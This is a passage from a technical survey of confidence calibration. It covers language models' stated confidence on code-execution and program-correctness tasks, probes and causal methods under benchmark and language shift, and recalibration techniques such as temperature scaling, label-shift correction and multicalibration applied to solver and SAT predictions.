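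| Model | Average stated confidence | Approximate accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 98% | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 66% | 0.257 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 56% | 0.317 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 51% | 0.420 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 45% | 0.477 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79% | 32% | 0.418 |

Every model except DeepSeek-R1 was overconfident by at least 24 points. Each of those five would have had a better Brier score if it had always given its overall accuracy as its confidence.

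The average confidence of R1, a reasoning model, matched its accuracy. R1's accuracy was 32 points higher than V3's, while its confidence was only 8 points higher. On harder questions, R1 was overconfident too. When Wang and colleagues asked which line a program would execute next, R1 was right about 73% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 93%.

Each model was also asked to imagine that its answer was wrong and then state its confidence again. On CRUXEval this lowered V3's average confidence from 90% to 67%, almost exactly its accuracy, and improved its Brier score to 0.194. However, the average gap, which the study calls "ECE", rose from 0.337 to 0.388, so calibration appeared to get worse by that measure.

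The same request made calibration worse where confidence was already accurate. On output questions from REval, another benchmark, Qwen3-14B was right about 95% of the time and its average stated confidence was 94%. After the request, its average confidence fell to about 72% and its Brier score worsened from 0.048 to 0.114. Its original confidence was nearly as high on the earlier benchmark, at 92%, although it was right only about half the time there.

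Studies outside programming report mixed results for reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* examined whether the certainty of a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty, regardless of whether the answer is right, and found that reasoning did not automatically improve the match. Estimates of internal uncertainty from token probabilities, hidden states and repeated samples also diverged for the same piece of reasoning, so a result for one signal may not apply to another.

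### Evidence from program writing

Spiess and colleagues studied the calibration of GPT-3.5-generation models that completed, wrote and repaired code. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 across tasks and confidence signals. Only 52% of GPT-3.5's single-line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests. Codex, an older model, was well calibrated at predicting the next token, which is what training rewards, but a line made of likely tokens can still do the wrong thing when it runs.

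*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that failing programs often had about the same token confidence as passing ones. In one example, a program that compared every pair of elements passed and one that compared only adjacent elements failed, but their confidence was similar.

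One study measured how well 17 signals ranked failing programs above passing ones in estimated risk. The signals included token probabilities, variation between samples and ratings by a language model. For each combination of model and benchmark, the best signal had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no signal was best for every combination. Six scores computed before the model had written any code did no better overall. Training models to follow instructions could increase their certainty about failing programs without consistently improving the ranking.

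Wei and colleagues measured how often sampled programs share an error. They had GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B each write six programs for every problem in an easy set of contest tasks, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all tests. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or more were wrong in the same way on 31% of problems for GLM4 and 49% for Qwen3. A confidence score based on agreement would have given these wrong programs at least 83%.

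With three programs from each model, the share fell to 6%. Part of the fall comes from the design, because any group of five must then include programs from both models, but the low figure still means that the two models seldom made the same mistake. The experiment does not show whether models share misreadings more often in output prediction, where they all work from the same code.

Training can improve calibration without much change in accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares several training methods on four program-writing benchmarks. A model trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, averaged 49.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.315. A model trained with CREDO, which trains a separate readout of the model's confidence, averaged 50.4% and 0.138. Most of the improvement came from the three harder benchmarks. On the easiest, where both models solved about 85%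 of the problems, ECE was 0.086 with GRPO and 0.062 with CREDO.

### Forecasting success before an attempt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tests how well Llama, GPT and Claude models predict their own success on 1,140 Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task and, separately, attempted it. The researchers turned reasoning off, because a model that reasons could solve the task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks they solved above the tasks they failed.

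Stronger Claude models were steadily less overconfident and appeared to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not describe current ones.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine tasks, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Every model still predicted success more than half the time, even after seeing the results of its earlier attempts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did learn to decline about half the tasks, which raised its profit, but its AUROC did not improve.

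Making progress on a task did not reliably correct the forecasts either. When models updated their estimates after each step of 500 software repair tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at ranking tasks after finishing than at the first step.

### Internal causes of inflated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked inside two models with about 3 billion parameters for the source of inflated verbalized confidence. Each model answered factual questions, rather than questions about code, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers then replaced each wrong answer with the right one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured how the model's preference for high over low confidence numbers shifted.

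They focused on cases where the replacement sharply lowered that preference, meaning the model had been more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one. By comparing the model's internal activity in the two versions, they identified a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. Many of the same components appeared on all three sets of questions, which suggests a general tendency to state high confidence.

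Zhao and colleagues then altered ten components while the model rated its confidence, without changing its answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Averaging replaces each component's activity with a fixed average, and steering shifts the activity by an adjustable amount.

| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Averaging | 0.018 | 0.161 |
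| Steering, medium strength | 0.063 | 0.146 |

Averaging nearly eliminated the calibration error, but steering gave the better Brier score. Since the answers were the same, steering must have kept more of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The study did not test whether the same components inflate confidence in predicted program outputs. If they do, reducing their influence could correct a general tendency to state 95% confidence, but it would not by itself reveal that the model had misread `range(1, 8)`.

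## Code confidence signals after a change of benchmark, language or semantics

Some confidence signals still rank a model's right answers above its wrong ones after a change of programming language, but a change of benchmark often makes them useless. Few studies have checked whether the probabilities stay calibrated after such a change. One found that calibration got worse while the ranking stayed reliable. If the language's symbols change meaning, accuracy can collapse, and there is little evidence that confidence falls with it.

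### Judging programs without running them

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) compared six predictors of correctness that do not run the code. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem, then gave a "Yes" or "No" verdict on whether each program was correct. Test suites supplied the true labels.

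A predictor can estimate whether a program is correct or whether a model's verdict on it is correct. If a model rejects a faulty program, its verdict is right even though the program is wrong. Predicting whether a verdict is right is closer to deciding whether to trust a predicted output, because verdicts and predicted outputs are both answers about existing code. The verdicts needed such a check because the models accepted correct programs and rejected faulty ones at an average rate of only 57–74%, where guessing gives 50%.

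Campos and colleagues tested two kinds of shift. In the first, they trained each predictor on one benchmark and tested it on the other, in both directions. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic contest problems, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. In the second, they trained on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested on another of these languages. The problems for all three languages came from the same pool, but no problem appeared in both training and testing.

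### Probes and the causal subspace

The simplest of the six predictors is the probability of the verdict token. Another, EigenScore, measures how much the model's internal states vary across several programs written for the same problem. The other four use the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The linear probe and the two causal methods read it just before the model outputs its verdict.

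A linear probe turns the hidden state h into a probability of correctness

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The model computes h anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to use. But the weights can pick up anything in h that accompanies correctness in the training data, including traits of one programming language. A related method, LAT, reads hidden states from a separate prompt that presents the problem and the program. It compares those of passing and failing programs for the same problem and finds the main direction in which they differ. Campos and colleagues used it only to predict program correctness.

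The two causal methods use only a part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, introduced them for language tasks, where they beat non-causal methods under distribution shift. Finding this part takes two programs, a base and a source. The procedure copies part of the source's hidden state into the base's and lets the remaining layers run:

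h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace copied from the source to the base. If the hidden state had three numbers and the subspace covered only the first, a base of (1, 4, 2) and a source of (−3, 0, 5) would give (−3, 4, 2). Training adjusts R until the model's verdict on the base matches its verdict on the source. Campos and colleagues used a six-dimensional subspace and trained only on programs that the model had judged correctly.

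Counterfactual simulation copies six coordinates of the model's state on a new program into its runs on 16 fixed base programs, then averages the probability that the model gives the new program's verdict in those runs. A high average suggests that the model's state encodes the verdict firmly. The value probe predicts "Yes" or "No" directly from the six coordinates, without the 16 extra runs, and its confidence score is the distance of its probability from 50%.

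### A new programming language

The table shows how well each method ranked right verdicts above wrong ones, measured by AUROC and averaged over the languages.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder: same language | Qwen3-Coder: new language | gpt-oss: same language | gpt-oss: new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Linear probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
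| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Some individual losses were large, which the averages don't show. The linear probe trained on Qwen3-Coder's C++ programs had an AUROC of 0.87 on C++ and 0.64 on Python. For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe beat the best non-causal method by 0.04 on average after a change of language. On gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly outperformed the best non-causal one.

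The gain on Qwen3-Coder came from the learned subspace, not from using only six dimensions. In new languages, value probes scored 0.70–0.75 on the learned subspace and 0.48–0.61 on random six-dimensional ones. However, a subspace can control the verdict without containing information about whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, yet a value probe on that subspace predicted correctness no better than one on a random subspace.

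The causal methods also lost their advantage when the target was program correctness. After a change of language, the value probe scored 0.81 on Qwen3-Coder and LAT scored 0.80, while the model's probability of "Yes" scored 0.76 without training on labelled programs. On gpt-oss, no trained method was significantly better than the model's own probability of "Yes".

### A new benchmark

No method reliably predicted verdict correctness on a new benchmark. For Qwen3-Coder, the three trained methods scored 0.69–0.74 on LiveCodeBench but 0.45–0.49, slightly worse than chance, when transferred to BigCodeBench. When transferred from BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench, the linear probe scored 0.52, while the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, about the same as the verdict probability (0.67). For gpt-oss, every transferred score was between 0.48 and 0.61.

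A change in the share of correct programs may explain some of these failures. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of gpt-oss's programs passed the tests, but the model judged only 45% of all its programs correct (a "Yes" verdict). The published rates imply that its "Yes" verdicts were right 89% of the time and its "No" verdicts 27%. On BigCodeBench, where 46% of its programs passed, the corresponding figures were 59% for "Yes" and 64% for "No". A probe that simply predicted that every "Yes" was right and every "No" was wrong would have an AUROC of 0.81 on LiveCodeBench and 0.47 on BigCodeBench, close to the actual linear probe's 0.83 and 0.48.

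This close match shows how a predictor can do well on one benchmark without detecting anything about individual programs, though it does not prove that the probe used the shortcut. The value probe is less able to use the shortcut, because its score depends on distance from 50% in either direction. It scored lower on LiveCodeBench (0.70) but kept more of its performance on BigCodeBench (0.60).

Program correctness transferred better. For Qwen3-Coder, predictors trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.58–0.66 on BigCodeBench, not far below the 0.59–0.69 of those trained there.

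### Hard problems and faulty programs

Much of this success came from recognizing problems the model tends to fail. The AUROC figures above pool programs from all problems, so a predictor can score well by ranking programs for easy problems above programs for hard ones, even if it cannot tell which of ten programs for the same problem is correct.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems. Nine pass on problem A and one passes on problem B. A predictor gives 90% to every program for A and 10% to every program for B. Of the 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect program, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. With ties counting half, the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The predictor is also perfectly calibrated. But it gives every program for the same problem the same score, so the AUROC within each problem is 0.5 and the predictor is no help in choosing a program.

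Campos and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC within problems. After a change of language, the methods scored 0.58–0.64 within problems for program correctness, compared with 0.67–0.81 when problems were pooled. A probe that read Qwen3-Coder's hidden state before the model had written any code, and so had only the problem to go on, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.89 in its training languages, as high as a probe on the judging step. Such predictors can help decide which problems need testing, but they are weak at choosing among programs for one problem.

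EigenScore gives one score per problem. It needs no labels, so it has no training distribution to depend on, but it can still work on one benchmark and fail on another. At predicting whether at least half the programs for a problem would pass, it scored 0.50 on LiveCodeBench and 0.66 on BigCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder. For gpt-oss, it scored 0.66 on LiveCodeBench and 0.52 on BigCodeBench.

### Stable rankings with unstable probabilities

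Campos and colleagues reported AUROC but no calibration measure, and a stable AUROC does not imply stable calibration. For example, Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were right about 74% of the time on Python programs and 68% on Java programs, but the AUROC of the verdict probability was higher on Java (0.69) than on Python (0.61). If the model's average confidence had been 74% in both languages, it would have matched accuracy on Python and been 6 points too high on Java.

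Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained one language model, Qwen3-8B, on records of eight models' past answers. Each record contained a question, the name of the model that answered it, the answer and whether the answer was right. The trained model then estimated the probability that a new answer was right.

It transferred well to models that were not in the records. On MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, its ECE was 0.017 for answers by Phi-3-mini and 0.029 for answers by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's own probability that its answer was right had an ECE of 0.074.

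Transfer to a new set of questions preserved the ranking but not the calibration. The table compares the model trained on MMLU with one trained on TriviaQA, both tested on TriviaQA.

| Training data | AUROC on TriviaQA | ECE on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |

Recalibration with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the first model's ECE to 0.031. Measuring AUROC alone would not have revealed the effect of the shift.

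Xiao and colleagues also found that a model generally predicted its own correctness no better than an unrelated model did, so one predictor could serve several code models, including new ones. They tested the approach on code that queries databases, where ECE was 0.033 or less, compared with at least 0.339 for the models' own probabilities. That result does not cover a change from one programming language to another.

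*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compared six models' stated confidence with their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were most overconfident in languages where their accuracy was low, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, they tended to be better calibrated or underconfident.

The paper compares this pattern to the tendency of less competent people to overrate themselves. A simpler possible explanation is that a model would produce the same pattern if it stated the same confidence in every language, like the satisfiability classifier that gave every answer 70% confidence.

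Even without any shift, signals that rank predictions about equally well can differ widely in calibration. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 13 uncertainty signals on seven code models that classified functions as vulnerable or defective. It measured ranking by the average accuracy of the remaining predictions as a user discards more and more of the least certain ones. For CodeBERT, several signals scored about 0.754 on this measure in vulnerability detection, but their ECE ranged from 12% to more than 35%.

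On defect prediction, recalibration reduced the ECE of one CodeBERT signal from 72% to 0.1%, but the signal still ranked predictions much worse than the best signals did. Rathnasuriya and Yang used training and test data from the same sources, so they did not measure the effect of distribution shift. But no signal was consistently reliable across both tasks and all seven models, so a signal that works on one task should be checked again before it is used on another.

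### Familiar symbols with new meanings

A program's text can stay the same while the rules of its language change. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on programs in a small version of C. The models were given formal rules defining what each symbol does and had to predict the final values of the variables.

One version of the rules swapped the meanings of common operators, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". Under these rules, `x = 10 + 3` sets x to 7. Another version replaced the operators and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which the models would rarely have seen. The first change is a concept shift for a predictor that receives only the program, because the same input now has a different answer. These models also received the rules, so their input still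 determined the answer.

The table shows accuracy on programs adapted from human-written code, with rules that describe execution one small step at a time.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |

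Familiar symbols with new meanings caused far more errors than unfamiliar symbols. The models probably kept falling back on the usual meanings. An inability to read the notation does not explain the errors, since the models could usually match a rule to its description in words. Accuracy also depended on the format of the rules. With exchanged meanings, QwQ scored 7% in one of the study's two rule formats and 71% in the other. On larger, randomly generated programs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% with the usual meanings to 39% with exchanged ones. These models are from 2025, and current ones are probably more accurate.

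Thimmaiah and colleagues reported accuracy but not confidence. If QwQ's confidence had matched its 98% accuracy under the usual rules and had not changed under the exchanged rules, the model would have been overconfident by 91 percentage points under the exchanged rules. Repeated sampling might not reveal the problem, since every sample could misread "+" in the same way.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Python programs that began with a line such as `len, print = print, len`, which swaps the names of two built-in functions. It compared the probabilities that models assigned to a continuation that respected the swap and to one that ignored it. Every model scored this way gave the wrong continuation the higher probability in all 1,000 tests. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, the margin was wider for larger models. The probabilities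 therefore gave no sign of the error, but the experiment does not show how much the swap changed them, and the models are now several generations old.

The opposite test keeps a program's behaviour and changes its names. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked small models to predict the outputs of functions after renaming the functions and their variables. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was right 64% of the time with either the original names or meaningless ones, but only 52% of the time with misleading ones.

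They measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each response. When they compared misleading names with meaningless ones, confidence in wrong answers fell on 26 of 50 tasks and rose on 24. They had rescaled confidence within each model and test condition, which may have removed a rise or fall common to all answers.

Misleading names also disturbed the link between confidence and accuracy. When the new names were only slightly misleading, accuracy rose gradually from about 38% to 42% over the middle of the confidence range. With highly misleading names, accuracy peaked at about 55% at fairly low confidence and dropped to about 33% at higher confidence. Accuracy fell sharply in both groups in the most confident tenth of responses. Le and colleagues think that these models had got stuck repeating text, which makes each next token almost certain even when the answer is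 wrong.

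## Recalibrating with a few solved instances from the new family

Recalibration adjusts a predictor's confidence to match measured outcomes and leaves the predictor itself unchanged. It needs true answers from the new family, which a user can often get by running the solver or the program. Between 25 and 100 solved instances are enough to correct confidence that is much too high or too low across a whole family. They cannot restore lost discrimination, and runs that time out can make the sample misleading.

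A user with a new family of formulas can draw some at random, solve them and compare the answers with the predictions. In many other fields the outcomes come late or never. For example, *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) considers lenders, who must adjust default probabilities for current borrowers before anyone knows who will default. The time needed to get outcomes by computation varies widely. A short Python function usually runs in well under a second, but the solver that Xu and colleagues used took a median of 10 hours on random 3-SAT formulas with 600 variables. At 10 hours each, 100 formulas would take 1,000 hours of processor time.

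### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling corrects all scores with a single number, T. For a yes-or-no prediction, it converts each probability s to its log-odds z = ln(s/(1 − s)), divides by T and converts back:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With T = 2, a score of 95% becomes 81% and a score of 60% becomes 55%. The user chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the solved instances. The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

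Temperature scaling never moves a score across 50%. Qwen3-1.7B stated an average confidence of 79% in its CRUXEval outputs but was right on about 32%, and no temperature can lower a score of 79% to 32%. Platt scaling can, because it replaces z/T with az + b, and a negative b lowers every score.

Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases. Suppose a user solves ten instances at each of four confidence levels:

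| Original confidence | Correct out of ten | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 40% |
| 70% | 7 | 65% |
| 80% | 6 | 65% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |

The observed accuracy drops from the second level to the third, so the method pools the two levels and assigns both their combined accuracy, 13 out of 20. It can correct errors of any shape that preserves the order of the levels, but it has to estimate more from the same data.

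*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the simplest correction, temperature scaling, often worked best. On one network for CIFAR-100, it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced ECE to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, raised ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 calibration images. With a few dozen solved instances, a user can fit only about one or two parameters.

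Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration and test data come from the same distribution. Calibrating on solved instances from the new family meets this condition if the later instances also come from that family. But if a classifier's scores are unrelated to the answers in the new family, recalibration can only push all the scores towards the same value.

### Correcting for a new base rate

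A satisfiability classifier may learn from a set in which half the formulas are satisfiable and then face a set in which a tenth are. If the formulas within each class look the same as before, which is the assumption of label shift, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × [r_new / (1 − r_new)] / [r_old / (1 − r_old)]

where r is the share of satisfiable formulas. A score of 70% has odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The old base rate has odds of 1 and the new one has odds of 1/9, so the new odds are 0.26 and the corrected score is 21%.

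Counting formulas gives the same answer. Suppose the predictor assigns a 70% probability of satisfiability to 70 of 500 satisfiable formulas and 30 of 500 unsatisfiable ones, which is 14% and 6% of each class. At the same rates, 14 of 100 satisfiable formulas and 54 of 900 unsatisfiable ones would get that score, so only 14 of the 68 formulas with that score, or about 21%, would be satisfiable.

The correction depends on knowing the new base rate. If 10 of 100 solved formulas are satisfiable, the estimate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The corrected score would be 15% if the true rate were 7%, and 26% if it were 13%.

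Under label shift, a user can also estimate the new base rate without solving any new instances. Suppose a classifier scores every formula either 70% or 30%, and 70% of satisfiable formulas and 30% of unsatisfiable ones get the higher score. If 34% of the new formulas get the higher score, then 10% of them must be satisfiable, because 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) generalizes this by choosing the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely. The method worked best when the researchers first calibrated the classifier on the old data. In a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), recalibrating with estimated class weights gave almost the same results as recalibrating with the true ones.

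If label shift may not hold, knowing the new base rate is not enough to determine the correction. Tasche discusses an alternative that multiplies every score by the same factor, chosen so that the average score matches the new base rate. The table applies both methods to the two-score classifier.

| | Label-shift correction | Proportional scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 70% (34% of new formulas) | 21% | 16% |
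| Score of 30% (66% of new formulas) | 5% | 7% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |
| AUROC implied in the new family | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Both columns average 10%, so the base rate cannot be used to tell them apart. Tasche notes that label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so a different AUROC in the new family would rule out label shift. In this example, the test would need many solved formulas. A sample of 100 contains only about ten satisfiable ones, so the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.08, nearly as large as the difference in AUROC between the columns.

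Label shift is plausible when someone has selected formulas from a familiar generator by whether they are satisfiable. It is much less plausible for a new family, since satisfiable graph-colouring formulas do not look like satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas.

### How many instances to solve

If a predictor's true accuracy on the new family is a, the accuracy measured on n randomly chosen instances has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For a true accuracy of 80%, that is 8 points with 25 instances, 4 points with 100 and 2 points with 400. With 25 instances, the measured accuracy would therefore fall within two standard errors, between 64% and 96%, about 95% of the time. A sample that small is enough to detect overconfidence in a predictor that assigns 99% confidence to every prediction, but not in one that assigns 85%.

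Measuring accuracy separately at several confidence levels takes more runs. If 100 instances fall evenly into five bins, each bin has 20, and an accuracy of 80% in one bin has a standard error of 9 points. More bins preserve more of the differences between scores but make each bin's accuracy less certain. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) analyses this trade-off for bins that hold equal numbers of instances. It finds that the best number of bins grows as the cube root of the number of solved instances, so eight times as many instances justify only twice as many bins.

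Sun and colleagues also show that, under label shift, old data can reduce the number of new runs needed. A user can fit the bins on plentiful instances from the old family and use the new ones only to adjust the base rate. Cutting the squared error of the recalibrated scores to a hundredth then takes about 100 times as many new instances, compared with about 1,000 times as many when the bins are fitted on new instances alone.

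Recalibrating runtime predictions often takes fewer runs, because each run shows the size of the error and not only whether the prediction was right. In the earlier example of a family whose runtimes are typically ten times longer than predicted, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.36 in log₁₀ seconds. Their average over 25 instances has a standard error of 0.07, so the user could estimate the factor of ten to within about 18%. This assumes that every run finishes, but the censored likelihood can include runs that do not.

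### The bias from timeouts

Suppose a user runs 100 instances and 60 finish within the time limit. The predictor is right on 57 of those 60 (95%) and on 24 of the other 40 (60%). The user can check only the finished runs, so the measured accuracy is 95%, while the true accuracy on all 100 is 81%.

More instances with the same time limit would not help. With 10,000 instances, the measured figure would still be close to 95%, with a tiny standard error. Of the 100 instances, the predictor was right on 57 and wrong on 3, and the other 40 did not finish, so its accuracy on the whole sample could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

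To remove the bias, the user can let a random sample of the unfinished runs finish. Ten of the 40 would be enough to estimate the overall accuracy with a standard error of about 6 points. Choosing the ten that seem closest to finishing would bring back part of the bias.

The user may also care most about the unfinished instances, because predicting them would save the most work. Accuracy on those instances is 60%, so a confidence of 95% would be 35 points too high.

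Timeouts also distort base rates. A local-search solver can find satisfying assignments but cannot prove that none exists, so every formula it finishes is satisfiable. A base rate estimated from its finished runs would be 100% for any family.

### Recalibrating on old families alone

Recalibrating only on solved instances from the old family may not keep a predictor calibrated on the new one. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of whether recalibration carries over to shifted data, mostly on images. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whatever the method. Temperature scaling on clean images kept ECE low under slight distortion but not under strong distortion. On a task of predicting clicks on advertisements,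 temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no recalibration.

Ensembles of separately trained networks did best in most of these tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The gain may be smaller on solver families, because combining networks that all misclassify the same formulas does not correct those errors.

Later studies mostly agree. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts recalibration could leave newer image models worse calibrated than before. For example, a model that states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time would get a temperature of 0.63, which raises its confidence to 90%. If it is right on 75% of a new family, the correction increases its error there from 5 points to 15. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on cloudy scenes. One model's ECE under heavy cloud was 0.403 with temperature scaling on clear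 scenes and 0.400 without it. Adding a Gaussian process on top of the model roughly halved its overconfidence under heavy cloud.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospitals and scanners. Single networks were better calibrated under shift when the calibration set also included unrelated pictures of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images. The textures often made calibration worse on familiar images, which would be expected if they mainly lowered confidence everywhere. They did not help ensembles, which worked best when each network had its own temperature before the predictions were averaged.

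Prediction intervals have the same problem. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared methods on seven datasets. On familiar data, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under the hardest shift, no method that made a prediction for every case kept its target coverage.

None of these studies tested predictors of runtime, satisfiability or program output. The closest evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues' correctness model, which became less well calibrated on a new set of questions. Recalibrating it with a small share of the new data restored most of the lost calibration.

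### Calibration across many groups

Multicalibration uses old data more thoroughly by requiring calibration on every group in a chosen collection. For SAT, the groups might include formulas with more than four clauses per variable, formulas with high modularity, and hundreds of others, and the groups may overlap. The algorithm in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* looks for a group and a score level at which the average score differs from the observed frequency by more than a tolerance α. It shifts those scores to remove the difference and repeats until no such group remains.

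The number of labelled instances it needs is of order

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest share of the population that a group may have. Squaring the number of groups only doubles the requirement, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Groups smaller than γ get no guarantee. A family absent from the data has a share of zero, so it gets none directly.

A guarantee for an unseen family requires further assumptions. One is covariate shift. If instances with the same features have the same chance of being satisfiable in both populations, the average error in the new family is

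E_new[Y − f(X)] = E_old[w(X)(Y − f(X))]

where f(X) is the predicted probability, Y is 1 for satisfiable formulas and 0 for others, and w is the likelihood ratio from weighted conformal prediction. Suppose the new family has 1.8 times the old share of high-modularity formulas and 0.2 times the old share of the others, with no other difference. The average error is zero within both groups, so any weighted sum of the two is also zero. The user does not need to know the weights in advance.

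The other assumption is that the chosen groups can express w. *HappyMap* (2023) states this condition for unsampled targets. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) shows that the benefit under shift depends on how well the learned functions represent w. Groups defined by modularity could not express w for clique formulas, which have almost the same average modularity as random 3-SAT but are much harder for a network trained on SR formulas.

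If the relation between features and outcomes changes too, groups based on features are not enough. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) defines groups by features and outcomes together. Its guarantee requires the collection of groups to include the likelihood ratio of features and outcomes between the old and new populations, which is hard to ensure for a family with no solved instances.

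### Calibration across training domains

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, treat each source of data, such as a hospital, as a domain. If a classifier gives some patients a 90% chance of illness, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, it may be relying on a feature whose relation to illness varies between hospitals. A classifier calibrated in every training domain is also calibrated on any mixture of them. Wald and colleagues prove a stronger result for unseen domains under strict assumptions: the classifier is linear, the features are normally distributed, and the domain does not affect the label directly. If the training domains are varied enough and there are more than twice as many of them as unstable features, a classifier calibrated on all of them cannot depend on the unstable features, and it stays calibrated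 on new domains of the same kind.

They also trained networks with a penalty for miscalibration in each training domain. Accuracy rose from 33% to 44% in the worst unseen region of a satellite-image task and from 67% to 76% at an unseen hospital. They did not measure calibration on the unseen domains in the main tests.

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) presents a method that also learns from several domains and should be well calibrated on a new one if it resembles a mixture of them. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it impractical to require training domains that reliably capture future shifts. SAT researchers can meet this requirement more easily than most, since they have many generators and benchmark families, but a new family may still not resemble any mixture of the old ones.

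### Detecting unfamiliar instances

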